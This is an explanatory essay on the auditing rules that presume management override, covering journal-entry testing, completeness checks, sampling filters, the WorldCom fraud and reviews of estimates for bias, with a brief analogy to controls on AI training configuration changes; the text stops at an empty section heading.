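# Audit procedures against management override, and whether they could be applied to AI model training

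## Management override and why auditors must always assume it

In an audit of financial statements, an outside accountant examines the accounts a company's managers have prepared and gives an opinion on whether they are free of serious error and falsehood. Shareholders and lenders use the opinion because they cannot inspect the company's books themselves. Auditors decide much of what to examine by judging where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, but under auditing standards they must treat management override as a real risk and test for it in every audit, whatever they think of the managers. Management override means that senior managers bypass or misuse controls that otherwise appear to work, in order to falsify what the company reports.

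Two bodies write most of the rules discussed below. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies in the United States and inspects the firms that perform them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which auditors use in more than 130 jurisdictions, according to its July 2025 fact sheet, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*.

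### Ledgers, estimates and misstatements

The figures in financial statements come from the general ledger, the company's master set of accounts, which keeps running balances for cash, sales, money owed by customers and so on. A journal entry is a record that changes those balances. When a company sells goods for $10,000 on credit, the entry adds $10,000 to what customers owe and $10,000 to sales. In most companies, software posts the routine entries and accounting staff enter the rest by hand. An entry for a sale that never happened would change the balances in the same way, so an auditor could not detect the fake sale from the ledger alone. Managers can also change the reported figures without changing the ledger, for example while combining the accounts of several subsidiaries. Accountants call this a top-side adjustment.

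An accounting estimate is an amount that a company has to judge because nobody can measure it yet, such as the share of customer debts that will go unpaid or the eventual cost of cleaning up a polluted site. A manager who wants to report a higher profit this year can do so by estimating that a few more customers will pay, and may even believe the estimate.

A material misstatement is an error or falsehood large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Under the IAASB's fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a fraud by a senior manager is ordinarily material whatever the amount, and it may cast doubt on the integrity of the person responsible for the company's controls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, similarly warns auditors in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*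 not to assume that a small misstatement is immaterial if somebody made it on purpose.

Intent separates fraud from error. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American standard on fraud in an audit, the auditor considers whether an intentional act has left the accounts materially wrong, but does not decide whether anyone has broken the law. The act may be theft, hidden by false records, or fraudulent financial reporting, where the false accounts are themselves the aim. Management override matters most for fraudulent reporting.

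An auditor provides reasonable assurance, which the IAASB describes as a high but not absolute level of assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. An auditor can follow every rule and still miss a fraud. The IAASB adds that this limit does not justify settling for unpersuasive evidence.

### Controls and the people above them

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its records accurate and its staff honest. The PCAOB's *AS 2110*, which deals with how auditors identify risks, gives the examples of approvals, reviews of transactions, and reconciliations, in which someone compares two records that should agree, such as the cash balance in the ledger and the bank's statement. For electronic records, the IAASB adds controls on who can change a live system, on the powers of administrator accounts, and on accounts that belong to no named person, along with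 reviews of the logs of user activity. Some of these controls prevent false records, and others detect them afterwards.

Many internal controls work by dividing a task between people. Suppose a clerk wants to send company money to a supplier that does not exist. If one colleague maintains the list of approved suppliers and another reconciles the bank account, the clerk needs each of them to either help or fail to notice. This works because the clerk cannot give either colleague orders.

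A chief financial officer can override a control that relies on other employees. She may have hired the people who operate it. She can decide who gets access to which system, approve an exception to the usual procedure, or tell a subordinate to post an entry tonight and promise that the paperwork will follow. The PCAOB notes in AS 2401 that managers can direct employees to commit a fraud or ask for their help with it. A reviewer who checks the form afterwards finds the right signature and sees nothing wrong. Only the board of directors and its audit committee, the directors who oversee financial reporting, rank above the managers, and they meet a few times a year and see largely what managers show them.

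When one person runs a small company, requiring that person's authorisation can make up for weak controls elsewhere, and the IAASB accepts that it may reduce fraud by employees. But the IAASB also notes that concentrating authority in this way creates good conditions for override. According to the PCAOB, senior managers at smaller companies perform more of the controls themselves, so these companies may have to rely on closer oversight by the audit committee.

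The IAASB's examples of management override include fictitious journal entries, altered assumptions behind estimates, sales recorded too early or costs too late, complicated transactions with a misleading structure, and changes to reports that would have drawn attention to something odd. It also mentions tampering with the logic of the accounting software and with the identities people use to log in to it. Automated processing may reduce the risk of innocent mistakes, but a manager can still change the amounts that the system posts automatically, and where systems pass information to one another, there may be little or no visible trace of the intervention.

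### Why management fraud is harder to detect

The IAASB states that an auditor is more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees. The main reason is that managers can often manipulate the accounting records, directly or through others, and override the controls meant to stop employees from doing the same. A manager who falsifies the accounts may even supervise the system that an employee would have to get around to steal.

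Managers are also among the auditor's main sources of information. Much audit work consists of asking people for documents and explanations, then checking whether the answers are consistent. Asking managers about fraud can tell the auditor something useful about their employees, but the IAASB considers it unlikely to reveal much about the managers themselves. It suggests also asking others, such as in-house lawyers and operating staff not involved in financial reporting. In AS 2110, the PCAOB similarly instructs auditors weighing managers' answers to bear in mind that managers are often in the best position to commit fraud.

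Managers may also collude with others to deceive the auditor. An auditor who doubts one explanation will usually look for a second. If a manager has arranged for two employees to give the same false account, the second makes the evidence look stronger even though it is worthless. The PCAOB's examples of collusion in AS 2401 include false evidence that controls have been working and a false confirmation from a colluding third party. Documents offer less protection than outsiders tend to suppose. The PCAOB acknowledges that audits rarely involve authenticating documents and that auditors are not trained as experts in forgery.

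Estimates are also difficult because an auditor can establish that a figure was too optimistic without learning whether anyone meant it to be. Some managers may not be sure of their own intent. The PCAOB observes that fraudulent reporting need not begin with a grand plan, since a manager may regard a misstatement as an aggressive reading of complex rules, or as a temporary one that better results will soon correct. The IAASB describes small adjustments that grow under pressure until they amount to material fraud.

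A reasonable sample of transactions has a fair chance of turning up a recurring mistake, because nobody is hiding it. But someone who knows how auditors sample can place a false entry where the sample is unlikely to fall. Both standard-setters warn that procedures that work well against error may fail against fraud.

### The presumption of override

Auditors normally work out where a material misstatement is most likely, test those areas hardest, and may test less where the company's controls work well. Management override undermines this approach because a control tends to still look effective after a manager has overridden it. Standard-setters have responded by limiting the auditor's discretion over where and how much to test.

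In the United States, paragraph .69 of the PCAOB's AS 2110 provides that the fraud risks an auditor identifies "should include the risk of management override of controls". In PCAOB standards, "should" means that the auditor must comply unless they can show that an alternative achieved the same objective. A fraud risk is also by definition a significant risk, which requires special audit consideration. Auditors must decide which risks are significant without regard to the effect of controls, so a company with good controls is not exempt.

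Because override can occur in unpredictable ways, the PCAOB directs auditors in paragraph .57 of AS 2401 to carry out a fixed set of procedures against it: testing journal entries and other adjustments, reviewing accounting estimates for bias, and examining the business purpose of significant unusual transactions. These are large transactions that are outside the normal course of business or odd in their timing, size or nature.

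The IAASB reaches the same conclusion more directly. Paragraph 40 of ISA 240 (Revised) requires the auditor to treat override as a risk of material misstatement due to fraud "irrespective of the auditor's assessment" of that risk, and paragraph 47 requires the procedures on the same terms. An auditor who sincerely concludes that override is very unlikely at a particular company must still perform the tests. The IAASB grants that the level of risk varies between companies, but holds that the risk is present in all of them.

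Paragraph 40 also requires the auditor to treat management override as a risk to the financial statements as a whole, since a manager with enough authority could falsify almost any figure, and then to consider whether it affects particular figures too. In one of the IAASB's examples, a company has an aggressive bonus scheme based on profit. The auditor concludes that managers might leave out expenses to reach the target, and so checks that all expenses have been recorded, in addition to performing the standard procedures. In another example, a company is close to breaching the terms of a loan, and the auditor examines more closely the value of its inventory and whether it has recorded all its debts. The prescribed procedures are thus a minimum, and paragraph 47 requires the auditor to consider whether they are enough.

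In AS 2401, the PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, so presuming a risk of override is not an accusation. Auditors should keep the possibility of fraud in mind regardless of their past experience with the company. A partner who has worked with the same finance director for years and trusts her has to run the same kinds of test as a partner who has just met her.

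Auditors must test for override at every company because they cannot tell beforehand where it has happened. A dishonest manager would take care to supply the reasons for trusting a company, such as clean records, controls that seem to work, and plausible answers. The tests probably find no fraud at most companies in most years, but the rule is justified even if override is rare. Auditors can limit the work to some extent, because they decide how many items to test and how to choose them. However, this discretion also lets an auditor satisfy the letter of the rule with very little work.

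Another drawback of a fixed list is that managers can read it. They know the auditor will look at journal entries, and the experienced ones know roughly how. The IAASB tries to offset this by requiring some unpredictability in every audit. An auditor might arrive at a site unannounced, change the sampling method, or examine balances too small to have drawn attention before.

### The revenue presumption, which auditors can rebut

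Both standard-setters tell auditors to presume one other fraud risk, in how a company records revenue, because revenue is a common target of fraudulent reporting. This presumption is less strict than the override rule because evidence can rebut it. The PCAOB's AS 2401 allows an auditor not to identify revenue as a fraud risk if the auditor documents the reasons.

The IAASB's 2025 revision leaves less room for rebuttal. According to its fact sheet, the revision shifts the focus from building a rebuttal to how limited the circumstances for one are. Rebuttal may be appropriate where the fraud risk factors (incentives, opportunities and attitudes that favour fraud) are not significant, but is ordinarily inappropriate where they are. The IAASB gives the example of a landlord who lets a single property to a single tenant. The rent is predictable, nobody judges the landlord's performance by it,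 and an independent firm keeps the books, so managers have little incentive or opportunity to falsify the figure. Interest income at published rates, recorded by a highly automated system, is a similar case.

Neither standard lets auditors set aside the risk of override in a similar way, and the difference makes sense. Whether revenue is open to fraud depends on facts about the business that an auditor can check, such as the number of tenants or the source of an interest rate. Override depends on managers' authority over records and staff. It is hard to imagine a company without such managers, and even the landlord with the simple lease has someone who can instruct the bookkeeper.

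### How the rule developed and which text applies now

American auditors have not always worked under this presumption. In the late 1990s their fraud standard was Statement on Auditing Standards No. 82 (SAS 82), issued by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It applied to periods ending on or after 15 December 1997, and its text survives as the PCAOB's *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit*. SAS 82 required auditors to assess the risk of fraud in every audit, because some risk is always present, but let them decide how to respond. An auditor could identify risk factors and still conclude that the procedures already planned were sufficient. The standard gave a detailed review of year-end adjusting entries as one example of what an auditor might do. It called for "an added sensitivity" to management override when auditors considered a company's controls,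 but prescribed no test for it.

SAS 99 replaced it in 2002. The new standard took effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2002, according to the later version of the PCAOB's *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit*. It kept the idea that auditors should fit their work to the risks they find, but it also required certain procedures aimed at override. These procedures are in paragraphs .57 to .67 of the PCAOB's copy and have the same paragraph numbers in AS 2401 today.

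The continuity exists because the newly created PCAOB adopted a body of AICPA standards on an interim basis in April 2003, according to its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. Some of those standards are still in force in much the same form. In 2010 the board moved the rules on identifying risks into a separate standard, now AS 2110, so the American presumption and the procedures for addressing it are in different documents.

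The IAASB (2025) announced its revision of the international standard ISA 240 on 8 July 2025, presenting it as a response to global scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud, which several large corporate failures had intensified. According to the fact sheet, the revision strengthens the responses to management override already in the standard, particularly the testing of journal entries.

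The revised ISA 240 applies to audits for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. If a company's financial year is the calendar year, auditors will first apply the revised standard to its 2027 accounts. The audit of its 2026 accounts, which they will finish in 2027, still falls under the earlier ISA 240 unless the country has adopted the revised one early, as the IAASB encourages.

Audits of American public companies remain under AS 2401 for now, but the PCAOB has begun to consider changing it. In June 2026 the board asked the public what its standard-setting priorities should be, and Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard setting priorities for the first time* reported that the candidates included revisions of AS 2401 and the closely related standard on illegal acts by clients. The project is now on the board's agenda. According to the PCAOB, it may bring the auditor's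 duties on intentional misstatement closer to the rest of the risk assessment, take account of new technology, and align AS 2401 with the revised ISA 240 where appropriate. As of November 2026 the staff were still evaluating feedback and drawing up a project plan, with no date for a proposal. The AICPA, which writes standards for audits outside the PCAOB's remit, has moved faster. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) reported in September that the AICPA's standards board had adopted a new fraud standard, SAS 151.

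### The parallel question for AI training

Companies that develop AI models also keep records and run controls, and their leaders have authority over the people who operate them. A laboratory makes a model by adjusting its weights, the numerical values that determine how the model responds to an input. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting those weights on data or rewards, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the run. A configuration change is an edit to the settings, data mixture, reward code or instructions that determine how the laboratory trains the model or how the model behaves. A laboratory could require a second person to approve such edits, restrict who can make them and log every one, much as a company does with its accounting software. The auditing standards were written for accounts, so applying their logic to training is an argument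 by analogy that must be justified for each procedure. As with accounts, the first question is whether leaders could bypass the controls on how the laboratory trains a model while those controls still appeared to work.

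## Testing journal entries

A manager who wants a false figure in the accounts needs someone to record it, so the first prescribed procedure is to examine the records themselves. In paragraph .58 of AS 2401, the PCAOB directs auditors to test the journal entries in the general ledger and any top-side adjustments. Auditors find out who can post and approve entries, obtain the population (the full set of entries and adjustments for the year), and check that nothing is missing. They also select some items, examine the evidence behind them, and question the staff who handle entries and adjustments.

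### Who can post and approve entries

An auditor first learns how entries reach the ledger. Under paragraph .59, this may include who can initiate an entry, what approvals it needs, and what form it takes, since staff at some companies type entries directly into the system without a paper record. The auditor also learns the usual number and size of entries. Suppose four accountants post about 300 manual entries a month, none above $2 million. A $40 million entry from the head of a division would stand out, but an auditor who did not know the usual pattern might miss it.

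The auditor then looks at the controls on entries. The PCAOB gives as examples templates with account numbers already filled in and rules on who must approve entries. Software may also produce an exception report listing entries that the system rejected or that somebody processed outside the usual limits. The auditor must judge whether these controls are suitably designed and whether the company uses them.

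In Appendix 4 of the revised ISA 240, the IAASB describes weaknesses that create an opportunity for fraud. One employee may both look after an asset and record transactions in it. People who prepare the year-end accounts may have administrator access to the system. Entries may appear under the name of someone who has left the company or moved to another department, which suggests somebody else is using that person's login.

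If auditors have tested these controls and found them effective, they may examine fewer entries. But AS 2401 still requires them to examine some, because a manager may have overridden the controls.

### Whether the population is complete

The company normally produces the list of journal entries and gives it to the auditor. Whoever prepares the list could leave out the entries the auditor would most want to see, and the auditor could not find them by selecting carefully from the rest.

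Paragraph 49(b) of the revised ISA 240 requires auditors to obtain evidence that the population is complete for the whole period. This explicit requirement is probably the revision's most important addition to the procedure. The IAASB explains that without such evidence, the later steps may do little against override. It also notes that the population may include top-side adjustments as well as ledger entries.

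American auditors have a similar duty under AS 1105, the general standard on audit evidence. It requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces, or to test the controls over it. Paragraphs .58 to .62 of AS 2401 do not mention completeness, but the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a guidance document by the board's staff, applies the AS 1105 rule to lists of journal entries.

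The basic completeness test is arithmetic. For every account, the following should hold:

opening balance + all entries in the period = closing balance

Suppose a company's customers owed it $4.2 million at the start of the year. The journal entries on the list add $31.5 million for new sales on credit and subtract $30.9 million for payments received. The closing balance should be 4.2 + 31.5 − 30.9 = $4.8 million. If the ledger shows $5.3 million, the list lacks entries that added a net $0.5 million. The auditor repeats the calculation for the other accounts. If the sales account also differs by $0.5 million, the missing entries probably recorded sales on credit.

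Adding up the journal entries alone would not reveal that one is missing, because each entry changes at least two accounts by matching amounts and the list still balances when a whole entry is removed. The auditor also needs opening and closing balances from other sources. The opening balance should agree with last year's audited accounts. The closing balance should come directly from the ledger, since a manager who can edit the list can probably also edit a summary of it.

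The test can miss entries that cancel each other out. Suppose someone posts a false $3 million sale on 30 March, reverses it on 2 April, and removes both entries from the list. The annual calculation is still correct, even though the sale inflated the first-quarter results. An auditor might find the pair by running the calculation for each quarter, or by looking for gaps in the entry numbers if the software assigns them in sequence.

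To find top-side adjustments, the auditor also compares the ledger with the financial statements. If the ledger shows sales of $80 million and the draft statements show $82 million, the company must provide the adjustments that explain the other $2 million, and the auditor adds them to the population.

Entries can also go missing by accident as they pass between systems. The IAASB suggests that auditors may need to consider whether the population of entries has stayed intact through every stage of processing. The PCAOB staff extend the completeness test to entries that auditors import into their own software.

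A successful completeness test means only that the auditor has all the entries. The auditor still has to find any false ones among them.

### Choosing which entries to examine

A large company posts far more entries than an auditor could examine by hand. Paragraph .61 of AS 2401 leaves it to the auditor to judge which entries to test and how many, but lists characteristics that improper entries often share. The IAASB gives almost the same list in Appendix 4.

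Entries to unrelated, unusual or seldom-used accounts are one warning sign. Someone who records a fictitious sale also has to record where the value went. Adding the amount to cash is risky because the cash balance will no longer match the bank statement. An account that nobody checks regularly is safer, as is one so large and miscellaneous that another item will not stand out. Genuine but rare transactions also pass through such accounts, so the auditor has to find out why the company used the account for that entry.

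Auditors also look for entries by people who do not normally make them. A finance director has staff to post entries for her. If she posts one herself, she may be covering for someone on holiday, but her staff may have refused to post it, or she may not have wanted them to see it.

Entries made at or after the end of a period, with little or no explanation, are suspicious because managers know by then how far the results have fallen short of the target, and so how large a false entry they need. Honest accountants also make many adjustments at this time, to correct errors and update estimates, so the missing explanation is a stronger reason for suspicion than the date.

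An ordinary ledger entry has to identify the accounts it changes, but some adjustments made before or during the preparation of the financial statements have no account numbers. Someone may have made such an adjustment directly in a draft of the statements, bypassing the controls on the ledger.

Round numbers, or numbers that keep ending in the same digits, can also be a sign that someone made up an entry. A month's real invoices rarely total exactly $5,000,000. The IAASB suggests using software to find amounts that occur unusually often, because someone who makes up entries may unconsciously repeat a number. Honest estimates are often round too, so a round number is weak evidence on its own.

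The type of account also matters. The PCAOB draws attention to accounts that contain estimates, complex transactions or dealings between parts of the same group, and to accounts with past errors or unexplained differences. It warns that false entries can turn up in other accounts too. It also suggests extra emphasis on items outside the normal course of business. Established controls usually cover monthly sales and payments, but they might not cover an entry for a merger or a sudden fall in the value of an asset.

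Auditors can narrow the search further if they know what pressures managers face. If a loan agreement limits a company's debt relative to its equity, the IAASB suggests looking for adjustments that improperly offset assets against liabilities. If managers have to meet a performance target, it suggests looking for year-end entries that the software automatically reverses afterwards.

Both standard-setters direct auditors to test entries made at the end of the reporting period, when managers often make fraudulent ones. They differ slightly on the rest of the year. Under AS 2401, auditors should consider whether they also need to test earlier entries, while paragraph 49(d) of the revised ISA 240 requires them to decide whether they need to. The IAASB's examples of reasons to test earlier entries include a long-running scheme built on complicated dealings with related parties, and outliers that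 software finds in the year's data.

### Why the filters matter more than the sample size

Auditors usually turn these warning signs into filters, such as "manual entries above $100,000, posted after the quarter ended, with no description". A simple calculation shows how much depends on these filters.

Suppose a company posted 1,000,000 entries during the year, of which 20 are false, and the auditor examines 60 at random. Each selected entry has a 99.998% chance of being genuine. The chance that all 60 are genuine is about 0.99998⁶⁰, or 99.88%, so the auditor has about a 0.12% chance of selecting at least one false entry.

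Now suppose the auditor applies filters that leave 400 entries, and that 10 of the false ones are among them. The auditor again examines 60, leaving 340 unexamined. The chance that the first false entry is among those 340 is 340/400. If it is, the chance that the second is also among them is 339/399, and so on for all ten:

340/400 × 339/399 × … × 331/391 ≈ 0.19

The auditor therefore has about an 81% chance of selecting at least one false entry. The auditor examines the same number of entries as before, but the filters have raised the share that are false from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 40, even though they also removed half the false entries. To get the same chance by random selection from the whole ledger, the auditor would have to examine about 79,000 entries.

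The result depends on some false entries surviving the filters. If only one of the 400 is false, the chance of selecting it falls to 15%. If none is, the auditor will find nothing and may feel reassured. Looser filters may keep more of the false entries, but they are not necessarily better. If they leave 4,000 entries, including 15 of the 20 false ones, the chance that a test of 60 includes a false one is only about 20%.

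An auditor with 400 suspicious entries could examine all of them. The PCAOB staff expect a good reason for leaving any out. One common deficiency they see is testing only some of the entries that meet the auditor's own criteria, without an appropriate rationale.

Good filters are based on a specific way that managers at the company could falsify its results. If they have promised to hold down operating costs, for example, the auditor could search for entries that reduce an expense and increase an asset. Generic filters are easier to avoid, because a manager who has read AS 2401 can add a few dollars to a round number and enter a plausible description.

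The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry they examine. If the auditor recognises only half, the chance of finding at least one in the filtered example drops from 81% to about 54%.

### Examining support and questioning staff

For each selected entry, the auditor looks for evidence that the recorded event happened and that the entry describes it properly. The IAASB wants auditors to look for the business rationale and ask whether the entry reflects the transaction's substance. For a sale, the evidence might be a contract, a delivery record and a later payment from the customer. A signed approval form is weaker evidence because it proves only that someone approved the entry.

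Internal adjustments are harder to check because they may not involve a customer or supplier. If an accountant moved $3 million from one category to another, the auditor would want to see the calculation and the reason, preferably in a document written at the time. A memo written after the auditor asked for it deserves less weight.

AS 2401 and paragraph 49(a) of the revised ISA 240 both require auditors to ask people involved in financial reporting about inappropriate or unusual activity in the processing of entries, though the PCAOB staff remind auditors not to rely on asking alone. Senior managers rarely post their own entries, so a fraud through the ledger usually needs the help of someone who knows that the paperwork does not exist. Junior accountants may therefore be especially useful to ask, although one who helped with a fraud may not tell the auditor.

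### WorldCom

*Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found that staff at WorldCom, then one of the largest telecommunications companies in the United States, made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and early 2002. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers had joined WorldCom's board to investigate the fraud after it came to light. They could not interview the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the controller (head of accounting) or anyone from Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's auditor. Their account therefore relies on company records and interviews with other employees.

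Most of the false amounts concerned line costs, which WorldCom paid to other companies for carrying calls and data. These made up about half of its expenses, and investors watched them closely as a share of revenue. In 1999 and 2000, the finance department lowered the reported costs by about $3.3 billion by drawing down accruals, which are amounts a company sets aside for bills it expects to pay. This is proper when the bills turn out lower than expected, but WorldCom staff often did it without checking for an excess, or saved an excess for a quarter when managers needed it.

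By the end of 2000, WorldCom had few large accruals left to use. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, then had staff capitalise line costs, which means recording them as assets. A company may capitalise equipment that will last for years and spread the cost over those years. But the line costs were ordinary running expenses, and accounting rules required WorldCom to deduct them from profit immediately. Over five quarters, staff moved $544 million, $560 million, $743 million, $841 million and $818 million of these costs into asset accounts. Without these entries, WorldCom would have reported a loss before tax in three of the five quarters. In the second quarter of 2001, it reported a profit of $159 million instead of a loss of $401 million.

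Sullivan's orders passed through the controller, David Myers, to the general accounting department. For the first quarter of 2001, a director there gave a manager a single page of amounts and account numbers with no other support. The manager had no concerns at the time, because she often posted entries of $500 million to $1 billion with no more support than that. In the third quarter, Myers gave the amount to a colleague in another department on a Post-it note that read "Assume $742 million".

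These entries had nearly every feature on the list in AS 2401. Staff posted them in the weeks after each quarter ended. Many were for enormous round amounts, such as exactly $560,000,000 on 17 July 2001. They had little or no documentation, and some went to accounts unrelated to the cost. In the fourth quarter of 2001, the payments for telephone capacity ended up in accounts for furniture and fixtures.

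Andersen did not find the false entries at WorldCom. According to Beresford and colleagues, it concentrated on identifying risks and assessing controls, and tested too few of the records to justify relying on those controls. Year after year it rated the risk of fraud as moderate at most. WorldCom staff repeatedly denied Andersen access to the computerised general ledger, turned down requests to speak to some employees, and gave it altered documents. Andersen did not report these obstacles to the audit committee. The investigators found no evidence that Andersen knew about the false entries, but they could not understand how it had overlooked hundreds of huge, unsupported ones.

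WorldCom's staff also knew in advance what Andersen would look at. In August 2001, a manager circulated Andersen's planned procedures, which included reviewing accounts for unfinished construction projects, where staff had put the improper line costs. Within days, the director in charge of the asset records had moved $544 million out of those accounts by creating ten new assets of exactly $54.4 million each. He rarely posted entries himself, so these were another warning sign. The investigators concluded that the timing clearly suggested an attempt to avoid detection.

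Andersen received one warning from WorldCom employees. In 2000, staff in the United Kingdom told the local Andersen team that American managers had instructed them to release $33.6 million of accruals, even though the staff thought the accruals were already too low. The British auditors told their American colleagues, who apparently accepted senior managers' explanation.

Many others at WorldCom knew or suspected that something was wrong but did not speak to an auditor. Some feared for their jobs, and others assumed that Sullivan, who was highly regarded, must have found a legitimate method. By early 2002, several employees were refusing to post the entries, and managers had to find others who would. An auditor who had questioned these people privately might have learned of the fraud, but this is far from certain, because two of those involved told WorldCom's own internal auditors much less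 than they knew.

The internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, eventually discovered the entries. Cooper reported in most respects to Sullivan. In July 2001, Myers had told the employee in charge of the system's security to keep Cooper's staff out of the area containing the corporate adjustments. In May 2002, her team began looking into the company's spending on assets. Sullivan asked her to postpone the work, but she went ahead. One of her managers, Gene Morse, obtained access to the journal entry system and quickly found the first of the entries. Around the same time, a director in the operations division gained full access for another project and within minutes found entries that he said "jumped off the page".

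On 17 June 2002, Cooper and a colleague asked the woman who had posted the entries what they were for. She did not know and referred them to her superiors. Her director also claimed not to know. Myers then admitted he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any. Cooper had already alerted KPMG, which had replaced Andersen as the outside auditor, and a member of the audit committee. WorldCom announced the false accounting on 25 June.

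WorldCom is good evidence that access to the complete ledger matters. Two people found the entries soon after they could see the system, while Andersen, the audit firm, lacked that access and missed them for more than a year. Andersen's audits also came before SAS 99, when American standards did not yet require auditors to test journal entries. Under the present rules, auditors could hardly do the required testing without access to the ledger. The IAASB now lists denial of access to records, and unwillingness to let auditors test key electronic files, among the possible signs of fraud.

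The case is weaker evidence of how well the test works against a careful manager, because a crude filter for entries above $100 million would have been enough. Sullivan's staff could have split the $560 million into 20,000 entries averaging $28,000. This would have taken much more work and probably more accomplices, and it would have made false entries much more common. If 20,000 of 1,000,000 entries are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 70% chance of including at least one. The auditor would then have to recognise that an ordinary-looking entry of $28,000 was false.

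### Searching the whole ledger with software

Software can apply filters to every entry in a ledger. The PCAOB says auditors may need software when entries exist only in electronic form. The IAASB suggests using it to check completeness and select items, and mentions data mining as a way to look for anomalies. More complex tools use statistical methods or machine learning to estimate what a company's normal entries look like, then rank entries by how much they differ from that pattern. This could reveal combinations that nobody thought to write a filter for, such as an account and an amount that are each ordinary but that the company has never used together.

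Because false entries are so rare, most of the entries a tool flags can be honest. Suppose a tool flags 18 of the 20 false entries in a ledger of 1,000,000, and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest ones. The auditor receives a list of about 10,018 entries, of which 18 are false. If the auditor tests 60 of these at random, the chance of including a false one is only about 10%. For the list to contain about 400 entries, as in the earlier example, the tool could wrongly flag no more than about 0.04% of the honest entries. Ranking the entries would help if the false ones came near the top, but an auditor could not know beforehand whether they would.

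A tool of this kind also measures how unusual an entry is, and an unusual entry may be honest. The entry for a company's first acquisition would probably score highly. But if a tool is trained on several years of entries that include a long-running fraud, it may treat the fraud as normal. By the third quarter of 2001, WorldCom's staff had come to expect the false adjustments, and a model trained on the earlier entries might have scored them as normal too.

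Auditors can also ignore what the software flags. PCAOB staff have observed a good practice at some firms, which require a team to consult colleagues if it does not use the firm's tool or does not test every entry the tool identifies.

### When the software itself posts a false entry

Most of the warning signs come from manual intervention, but managers can also change the accounting system so that it produces false entries automatically. The PCAOB staff warn that the risk of override is not limited to manual entries, and the IAASB cautions in paragraph A138 of the revised ISA 240 that an intervention in automated systems may leave little or no visible evidence.

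For example, a company's software records a sale when the goods leave the warehouse. In December, a manager has a programmer change the software to record sales when customers place their orders. Orders worth $6 million that will not ship until January now count as this year's sales. Each entry is for a real customer and has an ordinary amount, account and description, and the system posts it under its usual login. The completeness test also passes, because every entry is in the ledger and the balances agree. In January, the manager has the programmer reverse the change.

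An auditor could still find the problem by comparing December's sales with the shipping records, or by reviewing changes to the software. But comparing the program at the start and end of the year would miss a temporary change, so the auditor would need a reliable history of every version and who changed it. If the manager can also alter that history, the auditor has to rely on evidence from outside the system, such as the carrier's delivery records. The IAASB lists circumstances that may indicate this kind of fraud, including disabled audit logs and a company's inability to show that it tested program changes.

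The problem may grow as companies automate more of their accounting. The IAASB notes that accounts may be more susceptible to misstatement where complex software initiates transactions, such as AI or machine learning that calculates and initiates entries. It suggests that audit teams bring in forensic and IT experts in such cases. The experts would have to start with the software's code, settings and access records, because the entries themselves may look normal.

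## Reviewing accounting estimates for bias

A journal entry for an accounting estimate can be approved, supported by a calculation and explained in writing, and still misstate profit, because the amount depends on a manager's judgment about the future. Testing entries one by one is therefore a poor way to find biased estimates. Auditors also have to compare managers' past estimates with actual results and check whether this year's estimates all favor the same people.

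### How managers shift profit without a false document

Suppose customers owe a company $50 million at the end of the year. Some of them will not pay, so managers record an allowance, an amount they subtract from the debts and charge against profit. If they expect 6% of the debts to go unpaid, the allowance is $3 million. If they expect 5%, it is $2.5 million, and profit is $500,000 higher. In both cases the invoices are real and the arithmetic is correct, so an auditor who asks for support will receive genuine documents, but they may not prove that 5% is too low.

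Asset values can be just as sensitive. Suppose a company expects to receive $10 million from an investment in five years. To calculate its value today, managers choose a discount rate, the annual return a buyer would want for waiting and taking the risk. At 12% it is worth about $5.7 million, and at 9% about $6.5 million. If nobody trades anything similar, managers may be able to find some evidence for either rate.

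CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB's Latest 'Audit Focus' Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025) reported that the American audit regulator considers estimates to be often among the riskiest areas of an audit, because they involve subjective assumptions and uncertain measurements. According to *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 540 (Revised)* (2018), the External Reporting Board's local version of the international standard on estimates, internal controls over subjective judgments may need more manual steps, which managers can more easily bypass, ignore or override. A large bank can reduce this problem by having its financial products valued by a separate unit whose pay isn't tied to them. But the unit's staff may still report, a level or two up, to someone with a stake in the valuations.

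### The retrospective review

In a retrospective review, the auditor compares past estimates with actual outcomes to look for bias in one direction. The XRB defines management bias as a lack of neutrality in preparing information, a definition broad enough to cover honest optimism as well as deceit.

The auditor first chooses which estimates to review. If managers' bonuses depend on profit, for example, a large bad-debt allowance would be an obvious choice. The auditor then compares last year's allowance with the debts that went unpaid. If the allowance was $2 million and customers failed to pay $2.3 million, the auditor looks for the managers' mistaken assumption, perhaps that new customers would pay as reliably as old ones.

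Next, the auditor checks whether last year's estimates tended to miss in the direction that benefits managers. If they did, the auditor reconsiders this year's estimates as a whole, since managers who were too optimistic about customers last year may now also be too optimistic about warranty claims. In paragraph .65 of AS 2401, the PCAOB requires auditors who find a possible bias to evaluate whether the circumstances behind it create a risk of fraud. It gives the example of information suggesting that managers might order changes to this year's estimates to reach an earnings target.

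The XRB accepts a simple analysis of the figures for routine estimates, but riskier estimates may need a closer review of the underlying data and assumptions. The XRB also allows reviews over several years, which suit estimates that take a long time to resolve, such as the cost of cleaning up a polluted site.

Some estimates have no outcome to compare them with. A company may hold an investment for ten years without selling it, and a laboratory may never learn whether its judgment that a model was safe to release was right or just lucky. Auditors can compare the old estimate with a newer one, but this is weaker evidence because the same managers usually made both. For estimates of market value, even a known outcome may reveal little, since prices can change quickly for reasons unrelated to the managers. The XRB suggests that auditors instead look at narrower assumptions, such as forecasts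 of the cash an asset would produce.

### When auditors perform the review

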